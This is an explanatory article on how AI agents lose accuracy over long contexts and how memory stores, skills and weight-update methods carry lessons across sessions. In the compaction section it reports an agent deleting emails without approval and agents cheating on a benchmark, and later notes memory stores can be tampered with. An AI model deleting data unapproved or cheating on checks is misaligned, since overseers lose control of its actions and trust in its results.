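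However, dilution cannot be the whole explanation. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question verbatim for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2 per cent lower than without the filler. Scores also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked it so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens. Asking a model to recite the facts just before answering helped slightly. These are old models, and the effect varied greatly. GPT-4o lost only one point on the same problems with 30,000 blank tokens.

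*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) ran a broader test, comparing how 26 models answered questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model's score fell by 10.4 percentage points, and most models became more likely to invent answers about things the documents did not contain. One model's score did not fall, so the decline is not inevitable at that length. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one sign of this decline in agents is that they retry approaches they have already noted as failures.

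Mittal attributes the decline in models' performance on longer tasks to the number of steps rather than the length of the text. In one test, models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every attempt with 4 links but in only 13 per cent with 16. In separate tests, shortening the history made the decline steeper, which suggests that length was not the cause. But shortening it also removed some of the model's earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate length. The tasks were synthetic, the models are now old, and current agents complete far longer jobs.

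### Early mistakes that persist

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), simulated users revealed a task piece by piece. Models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is probably because a premature answer contains guesses, which stay in the context and conflict with what the user says later. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are able to do these tasks but misread what the user wants.

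An agent can keep an error in its memory even after seeing direct evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose running memory placed it in the bathroom and recorded that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot through several more updates, although it repeatedly saw that the pot was empty.

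*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 of the failed agent runs it examined, or 72 per cent, evidence against the agent's error was available before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on. When they did make a new plan, it typically changed the next action but kept the false belief. These figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs and an agent that corrects its error in time may succeed.

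Past errors also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and reports that asking models to check their own work did not fix it. Hiding older turns helped, but only because the task did not depend on them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), from the same line of research, reports that the effect does not depend on model size but disappears when models reason before they answer.

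Models do not always hold on to their initial beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models' beliefs as they planned successive experiments and ruled out entrenchment. The first results seem to have overwritten most of the models' prior beliefs. A prompt that urges a model to give new evidence more weight could make this overreaction worse, so the same remedy will not suit every task.

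### What compression loses

When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses ask a model to summarise the history and then continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *KVMem* (2026) explains that no summary is completely safe because a summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories can produce the same one, and a later question may depend on a detail that differs between them. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to rules are lost first.

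Compaction can also lose instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. Before compaction, it obeyed in all 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. Across wider tests, only 17 per cent of such instructions survived in the summaries. Using a separate program to extract instructions and attach them to the summary raised this to above 90 per cent.

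Task scores can hide what compaction loses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that forcing compaction earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming and research tasks. The agents could recover most of what the summaries left out by rereading their own files. But in one task, the three rules against cheating existed only in the context. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, because each summary was based on the previous one. Some agents cheated, but they had begun before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain why.

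Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real programming sessions kept 81 per cent of users' requirements, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which mostly used smaller models and inserted instructions into unrelated text. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work. Many lessons from feedback are instructions about how to work, such as "Don't use the old tax table", which can't be recovered from the finished invoice.

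A model might do better if it chose what to compress. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four recent models that choice and kept the removed passages in an archive they could consult. With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on questions about US government finances rose from 21 to 56 per cent. The advantage shrank as the limit grew. Claude Opus 5.5 used the option in only 4 per cent of tasks. Without advice on when to compress, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compressed too early, and at limits of 128,000 tokens and above they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction.

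### Could a longer window replace lasting memory?

The large model's cache would take 1.2 TB for the job in the previous section that produces 3.75 million tokens of relevant text in six months. That is expensive for one assistant, but compressing the cache by a factor of 38.6 would reduce it to 32 GB, so memory cost alone does not rule out very long contexts.

A more basic problem is that even a very long context window lasts only as long as the session. The firm could save the whole transcript and reload it on Friday, but the lesson would then survive because the harness had saved the transcript as an external store.

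The choice is therefore between reloading everything and reloading a selection. Reloading everything avoids guessing what will matter later. Plain in-context learning is a strong method in Continual Learning Bench, and it works well when the relevant history fits comfortably in the window. Over months of work, however, the model would have to find and apply a few corrections among millions of tokens, far beyond the lengths at which performance already dropped in the document test. Even EdgeBench, which compares contexts of 200,000 and a million tokens, covers far less than six months of work. If the model instead reloaded only a 30-token note about the invoice layout, the note would take up only about 10 MB of cache.

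## Carrying lessons across sessions in notes, memories and skills

A harness that reloads only part of an agent's past selects what to save, then selects which saved items to load into a new session. A lesson can get lost or distorted at either step, or while it is stored.

### From Monday's correction to Friday's invoice

The invoice correction has to pass through several steps before it helps on Friday. The model first chooses what to save. "Tax goes on its own line" is worth saving, but a request to leave the tax off one draft is not. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents adopt updates that are meant to last and keep their established rules when new evidence is temporary or applies to only one situation.

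The model then writes the lesson down, and may leave out the condition that makes it true. If it writes "the user wants tax on its own line" without specifying invoices, the assistant may also apply the lesson to price quotes. Next, the harness organises the stored notes. If it merges this note with one about a subsidiary that uses another layout, it may corrupt both.

On Friday the harness has to retrieve the note and put it into the context at the right time. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that the value of a past experience depends on what the agent is doing when it recalls that experience, so its system decides when to recall something while the agent works. If each of the five steps so far had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the lesson would reach Friday's session intact 77 per cent of the time. When the accounting software changes in June, a person or a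 program also has to correct or delete the note.

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with a loose policy on saving picks up new facts quickly but fills its store with duplicates and contradictions. Because the harness retrieves only a limited number of entries, these crowd out useful ones.

### Where the designs come from

Most current designs descend from Reflexion, ExpeL and Voyager. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes Reflexion as storing verbal feedback from earlier attempts to improve later ones, and ExpeL as extracting reusable lessons from successes and failures. Voyager built a library of skills as executable code. Their successors include Agent Workflow Memory, which turns records of finished tasks into general workflows, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running collection of strategies and code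 snippets.

The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes a shift from storing trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did and saw) to drawing general lessons from them. The reasons it gives are that records of single episodes help mainly with the task they came from, and that a store growing without limit spreads old errors into new work.

### Mem0: short facts found by similarity

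Mem0 extracts short facts from conversations (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025). After each exchange, a language model receives the two new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories in its database. The model then chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

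To find similar memories, the system converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to illustrate. If "tax goes on its own line" is at (3, 4) and "tax goes in a column" is at (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A note about office holidays at (4, −3) would score 0 against the first. The two tax notes contradict each other but score almost as high as identical notes would, because the score reflects shared topic rather than agreement. Mem0 therefore needs a language model to make the final decision. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph of people, places and things and the relationships between them. It marks an outdated relationship as invalid instead of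 deleting it, so the system can still answer questions about the past.

Chhikara and colleagues tested both versions on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. Another language model judged the answers.

| What the model received | Score | Tokens of context | 95% of answers arrived within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 72.9 | 26,031 | 17.1 s |
| Mem0, graph version | 68.4 | 3,616 | 2.6 s |
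| Mem0 | 66.9 | 1,764 | 1.4 s |
| Best result from searching passages of the conversation | 61.0 | up to 512 | 1.9 s |
| Memories saved by ChatGPT | 52.9 | 4,437 | 0.9 s |

Rereading the full conversation was the most accurate method, so for conversations of this length Mem0 saves time and money but loses some accuracy. Its developers ran the test with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the questions tested only recall.

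The early 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory feature did worst on questions about when things happened, scoring 21.7. Most of the memories it had saved lacked dates, even though the prompt asked for them.

### ACE: a playbook that changes by small edits

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes ACE, a method that keeps a long list of strategies, warnings and useful code, called a playbook, and puts it into the context for each task. One language model plays three roles. The generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector examines the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons. The curator turns those lessons into short new entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a language model, merges the new entries into the playbook, and a separate step removes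 near-duplicates.

The design is a response to the risk that a model can lose most of its memory by rewriting the whole thing after every task. Editing one entry leaves the rest of the list intact. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites the whole memory, on AppWorld. In this benchmark, agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 the agent scored with no memory.

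A comparison within ACE supports this explanation. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3 without ACE, 56.9 with a version that rewrote the whole playbook, and 70.3 with small edits. The small edits therefore account for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. Over all AppWorld test tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 42.4 to 59.5 with ACE as it learned during the tests without seeing correct answers, compared with 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

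In AppWorld, an agent can tell whether its code ran. FiNER, a test in which the model labels items in financial reports, gives no such feedback. ACE raised the FiNER score from 70.7 to 76.7 when it received the correct answer after each item, but lowered it to 67.3 when it did not. On a second financial test, which involves calculation, ACE helped even without the answers.

Occasional bad lessons did little damage. When the researchers told the reflector to produce harmful advice at every fifth step, the FiNER score was 76.1, compared with 78.3 without sabotage. The score dropped below the starting level only when they sabotaged every step. But the reflector saw correct answers at the other steps, and an assistant in an office usually does not see them.

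### Skills and instruction files

The harness loads an instruction file, often written by a person, at the start of each session. The agent opens a skill only when it faces the type of task the skill covers. A long instruction file therefore takes up context in every session, whereas a library of many skills takes up little until the agent opens one. However, the agent has to recognise which skill applies.

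Agents that write their own skills can learn the wrong lessons from a successful run, because it may include useless or harmful steps alongside the ones that worked. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called KEEL. After each task, a checking program reports which requirements the result met. One model call links each check to what the agent did, and other calls write skills from the checks that passed and lessons from those that failed.

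KEEL tracks each claim within a skill separately. A claim with weak support starts as a draft, which the agent doesn't see. With better evidence it becomes provisional, and if the agent uses it in a later task and the relevant checks pass, it becomes confirmed. The system hides a claim when there is direct evidence against it, and gives a corrected claim a new identifier. Under these rules, "tax goes on its own line" would be confirmed after the next good batch of invoices and hidden after the first failure in June, while the claim about the purchase-order number would stay in place.

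Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 families, each a sequence of related tasks of rising difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.0 per cent of the tasks without memory, 53.6 per cent with the benchmark's own method of writing skills, and 65.7 per cent with KEEL. Lessons from failures helped more than skills did. The model completed 63.9 per cent with lessons alone and 59.0 per cent with skills alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, KEEL beat the benchmark's method by only 2.4 percentage points, or four tasks, which could be chance because each task was attempted only once.

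The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, falling from 37.3 to 28.9 per cent. It may have analysed its own runs badly, or the extra material may have confused it. KEEL also raised the cost per task with Opus from $0.19 to $0.80, which works out at about $2.80 for each additional task completed.

### Agents copy the mistakes they store

KEEL depends on a reliable check of each result. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens when that check is poor or missing. They studied three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. For each new task, an agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their solutions and used them as examples. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

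The researchers varied which finished tasks entered the memory. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
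| The same, minus records that had led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two of the three agents tested. This happens because an agent tends to reproduce the solution it retrieves, especially when the old task resembles the new one. If the stored solution is wrong, the agent repeats the error and stores the result, which passes the error on to later tasks. To confirm this, Xiong and colleagues replaced the retrieved driving solutions with correct ones. The performance gap between the real memory and this error-free version widened over time, both when the agent stored everything and when a language model approved what it stored.

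In the last row of the table, the system deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it often enough and the average result of the tasks that used it is too low. This also removes records that look correct but make poor examples. A stricter version, which also deleted rarely used records, kept the hospital agent's score at 42.9 with 248 records, compared with 1,012 records without deletion.

The remedy depends on judging the records well, however. When the language model decided both what to store and what to delete, the network agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1. The best results came from checking each solution against the known answer, which stood in for a human reviewer. In the published version, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that the outcomes of later tasks already provide evidence about the quality of stored records. An office assistant could use this evidence if its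 harness recorded, for example, which notes it had loaded before an employee rejected an invoice.

### Good lessons that go bad through rewriting

A memory built from correct solutions can still make a model less accurate. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. The puzzles came from a version of ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Working from the correct solutions, the model wrote lessons into a memory and revised it after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100 per cent to about 54 per cent. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

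The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 per cent after ten passes. They chose puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which favours the no-memory score. This does not affect the comparison between the first pass and the tenth, where accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points.

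Rewriting damaged the lessons in three ways. The model combined lessons from puzzles that only looked alike. It dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the agent misapplied the lesson to related tasks. And when it saw many similar examples, it recorded their surface details instead of the general method.

More capable models showed the same rise and fall. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let a coding agent inspect, revise and delete its own memory freely over 400 steps:

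| Model | No memory | Best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end. The team also ran seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and ACE, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting. Long contexts did not cause the declines, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

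To find a remedy, the team restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. It scored 43.2 when it could rewrite freely, 50.0 when it could only add entries, and 64.0 when it could add and delete but not edit. It scored 70.0 when it could only add entries and could not see the old ones while writing, and 76.6 when it kept the raw records and no lessons. In another experiment, the agent could choose between keeping a raw record and writing a lesson. It mostly kept the records, and generally did better than an agent that had to write lessons at every step.

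These results support ACE's use of small edits but cast doubt on how much its lessons add. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54 per cent of tasks without memory, 79 per cent with ACE and 90 per cent with all the raw records in its context. Results on AppWorld were more mixed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best there with ACE. Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that raw records cannot replace lessons forever, because the records grow without limit.

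### Old and new lessons compete

Raw records also cause problems when the type of task changes. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) trained agents on one type of task and then another, using 200 examples of each and a single shared memory. In ALFWorld, the agent first learned to put an object somewhere, then to clean an object and put it somewhere. The instructions for the two tasks are almost the same, so a similarity search easily returns a record from the wrong task.

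An agent that had seen only the cleaning task succeeded in 80.5 per cent of tests when it used raw records and 65.5 per cent when it used short written insights. When the agent first learned a simpler task, taking an object and putting it down, its score fell to 71.0 per cent with raw records but rose to 72.0 per cent with insights. The records from the simpler task lacked the cleaning step, while the insights were general enough to help with both tasks. In a second environment, the earlier experience likewise lowered the score with raw records by 7.5 points and raised the score with insights by 9.

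Earlier experience in raw form did most of its damage on hard tests. It lowered the success rate by 26 points, or about 12 tests, on the 46 ALFWorld tests that the agent failed without any memory, but did no harm on the easier ones. An agent that cannot solve a task by itself depends more on what it retrieves, so a misleading record harms it more.

Hu and colleagues also tried storing each insight separately, so that the agent could pick out the relevant ones. In one direction in the second environment, this raised the benefit of earlier experience from 9 to 15 points. But the agent started from a much lower score, so it finished at 47 per cent, compared with 55 for bundled insights. In the opposite direction, separate storage removed the benefit because the insights were nearly identical and the search could not tell them apart.

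The preference for insights here still seems compatible with the finding that raw records beat written lessons, because each insight came from a single episode, whereas the lessons that decayed had been rewritten many times. Raw records also did better in Hu and colleagues' own test when the task stayed the same. For the invoice assistant, this suggests keeping past invoices as examples for the customers they belong to, and writing a short general lesson once for use elsewhere.

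### Reading, editing and removing what the system learned

Deleting one bad entry can repair a text store without retraining. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied an agent that shopped on a simulated website. One workflow in its memory led it to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". After they deleted that workflow, the agent's success rate rose.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect this to be useful when an expert spots an outdated entry or when privacy law requires a company to erase someone's data. Text can also move between models, so a firm that changes supplier could take its notes along. That would weaken the lock-in Patel expects, although the new model might use the notes less well.

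Deleting an entry does not always remove everything that came from it. An agent may already have copied a wrong solution into later records, or merged a customer's details into a general lesson. KEEL makes this material easier to trace, because each skill claim cites the checks and actions behind it. But KEEL keeps claims after hiding them, so a firm that had to erase the data would need to delete those too. Easy editing also makes a store easier to tamper with if an outsider can get text into it.

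## Learning by updating the weights

A lesson stored in the weights, unlike a saved note, can include skills that are hard to put into words, like playing the saxophone in Patel's example. The main difficulty is that training a network on something new tends to make it worse at what it learned before.

### Why new training erases old abilities

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on addition facts involving the number one, then on facts involving the number two. As the network learned the second set, it forgot the first. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and large language models still have it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the 1989 study, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) calls it a persistent challenge when developers fine-tune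 a model on one task after another.

The cause lies in the gradient step, the basic operation of training:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the model's error on the new material, the gradient ∇L_new shows how that error changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. The formula has no term for the old material. The old abilities depend on the same weights, so they change too, and the update does nothing to restore them.

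A model with two weights shows how training on a new task can cause errors on an old one. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2, which the weights (1, 1) produce. The new task has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Since x₂ is 0, the gradient for w₂ is also 0, so training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4. The weights (3, −1) would have fit both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't change w₂.

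### Penalties, replay and added modules

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L is the total that training now minimises, and L_new is the error on the new material. The sum runs over all the weights. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i. It is an entry of the Fisher information matrix, calculated as the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's outputs when the weight changes slightly. λ sets how strongly training protects old abilities relative to learning new ones.

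In the two-weight example, F is 1 for both weights, under the usual assumptions for this kind of prediction. With λ = 1, training stops at the weights (2, 1). The new answer is 2 when it should be 3, and the old answer is 3 when it should be 2. The penalty has halved both the damage and the learning. It misses the solution (3, −1) because it treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how a change in one could offset a change in the other.

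Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example, training on both tasks together leads to (3, −1), with no error on either. Lin and colleagues call replay effective but inefficient, because the amount of material to rehearse grows with the model's experience. Large language models also go through many rounds of training, so a developer has to rehearse both general knowledge from pre-training and instruction-following from later training.

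Distillation trains the changing model to keep giving the same outputs as the old one. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) notes that this generally also requires stored data from each earlier task, on which to compare the two models' outputs.

The last classic remedy keeps the old weights fixed and adds new ones. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many. Removing BA restores the old model exactly. But while BA is active, it affects the output for every input, including those from old tasks, so LoRA can still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learns less.

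### Changing a few slots in a large memory

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a single fact should need only a tiny share of a model's weights. They built a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced the MLP in one of its 22 layers with a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights that persist between sessions. For each token, the layer's four heads each select the 32 slots whose keys best match the token's query, and the layer combines their values.

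Fine-tuning every slot that the model uses for a new fact still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore updates only the slots that the new material uses unusually often. It scores slot i with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

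Here c(i) is the number of times the model uses slot i on the current batch of training text, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (Lin and colleagues used 1,000), and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model uses the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 2 per cent of the uses on the new fact but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1), which is zero. Another slot accounts for 0.5 per cent of the uses but appears in only 9 ordinary batches, so it scores 0.023 and is the better place to store the new fact.

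To test the method, the team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Each training step used many paraphrases of a single fact and updated 500 slots. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, 71 per cent after LoRA and 11 per cent after sparse memory fine-tuning, though the model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

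These figures somewhat understate how well LoRA can do. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that worked best for each method. When they gave LoRA sparse memory's simpler optimiser, one run scored 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, about a third below the 0.14 scored by runs that had learned almost nothing. Sparse memory still did better on the new facts, scoring over 0.7. It also forgot less when all the methods used the optimiser that worked best for LoRA.

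The test covered only facts, which a model can also look up in an external store. Lin and colleagues hope the method will eventually help agents become better programmers, a skill for which retrieval is less suitable, but they have not tested this. Their model also had its memory layer from the start of pre-training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and tries a second way to choose slots. It also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

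### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

A correction is often too short to train on effectively. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) proposes that the model should turn new information into its own study material. The method, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program then fine-tunes the model on the passage and these statements using LoRA. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

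The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The program tests each one separately, keeps the one that improves the answers most, and trains the model to write more like it. The researchers ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, then tested it on new passages, one at a time or 200 together. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

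| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's statements, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing. With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from restating the material, which the model could already do before the outer loop trained it. That training added only 2.8 points. Even after SEAL, the model answered more than half the questions wrong, although the researchers had chosen passages it could fully understand in context. A firm with a few documents would get more accurate answers by loading the text into the model's context.

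In a second test, a model with a billion parameters chose its own training settings for puzzles from ARC, the benchmark of coloured grids. These included the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. Its self-edits led to a correct answer in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop. But the higher figure comes from only 40 attempts on eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training.

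SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits in sequence, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Testing a single self-edit also takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 tests in one round would take two to three hours if run one after another. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for each passage, and an office correction doesn't come with them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up that uses Qwen3-8B, points out that in both projects the model can choose only its training data and settings, while people determine the procedure that updates the weights. It is therefore debatable how far this counts as self-improvement.

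### Self-distillation: moving a lesson from the context to the weights

A model that has a good example in its context can usually follow it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this ability to train the weights. They give one copy of the model, the teacher, a task and an expert's solution, and give another copy, the student, only the task. The student writes an answer, and at each token the program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

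The method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

Here x is the task, c is the expert's solution, π_θ(·|x) is the student's distribution of answers, and π(·|x, c) is the teacher's. Suppose the student is about to write a date on an invoice and gives a probability of 60 per cent to starting with the month and 40 per cent to starting with the day. The teacher, with a corrected invoice in its context, gives 5 and 95 per cent. The divergence at this token is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. At tokens where the two copies agree, it is zero, so training has little reason to change what the model does there. (In practice, the team got the best results from a version of the formula with the two distributions swapped.)

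Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's exact words, including differences of style irrelevant to the lesson. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42 per cent of problems alone and all of them when it acted as the teacher, with the relevant solution in context. Yet the teacher's outputs stayed closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned model's did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. Training the student on answers the teacher had written in advance worked less well than training it on its own answers, so a good teacher explains only part of the benefit.

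Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and largely kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. They describe this in the abstract as learning "without performance regression", but later acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains.

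The team also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The "indirect" questions in the table, such as which countries required humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts but did not refer to them directly.

| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
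| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article placed in the context | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation almost matched a system that was always given the right article. A real search would sometimes return the wrong one, so the gap may be smaller in practice than in the table.

The method needs a model that learns well from its context. On the science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the method would suit the much larger models that companies deploy. But it takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there is no text.

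These experiments relied on expert solutions, which is a bigger obstacle to use at work. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead provides the teacher with feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message. This method also works better with larger models, but it can do worse than standard reinforcement learning with weak ones, and a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes failures of such methods in models that reason before answering, so results from one kind of model may not carry over to another.

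### Test-time training: learning while reading

Instead of storing a long text as keys and values, a model can train on the text as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, developed a version of this for language models. The model reads 1,000 tokens at a time and tries to predict each one from those before it. After each batch, it takes a gradient step to reduce its prediction errors:

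Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over batch i)

W stands for the weights that may change, and η is again the step size. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 such steps. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model must rely on its updated weights for anything earlier.

Three design choices keep the updates stable. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network's layers change. Each of these layers also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training. Finally, the original training simulates reading and updating on each training text, then adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates. In a small test without this preparation, the updates helped only slightly.

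The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better than a similar model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens it was 2.7 times faster. However, much of its advantage in prediction appeared near the start of the text, even before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt the model to the rest.

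The model was poor at recalling exact details. The researchers hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text within reach of attention | Passkey found | Passkey found with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
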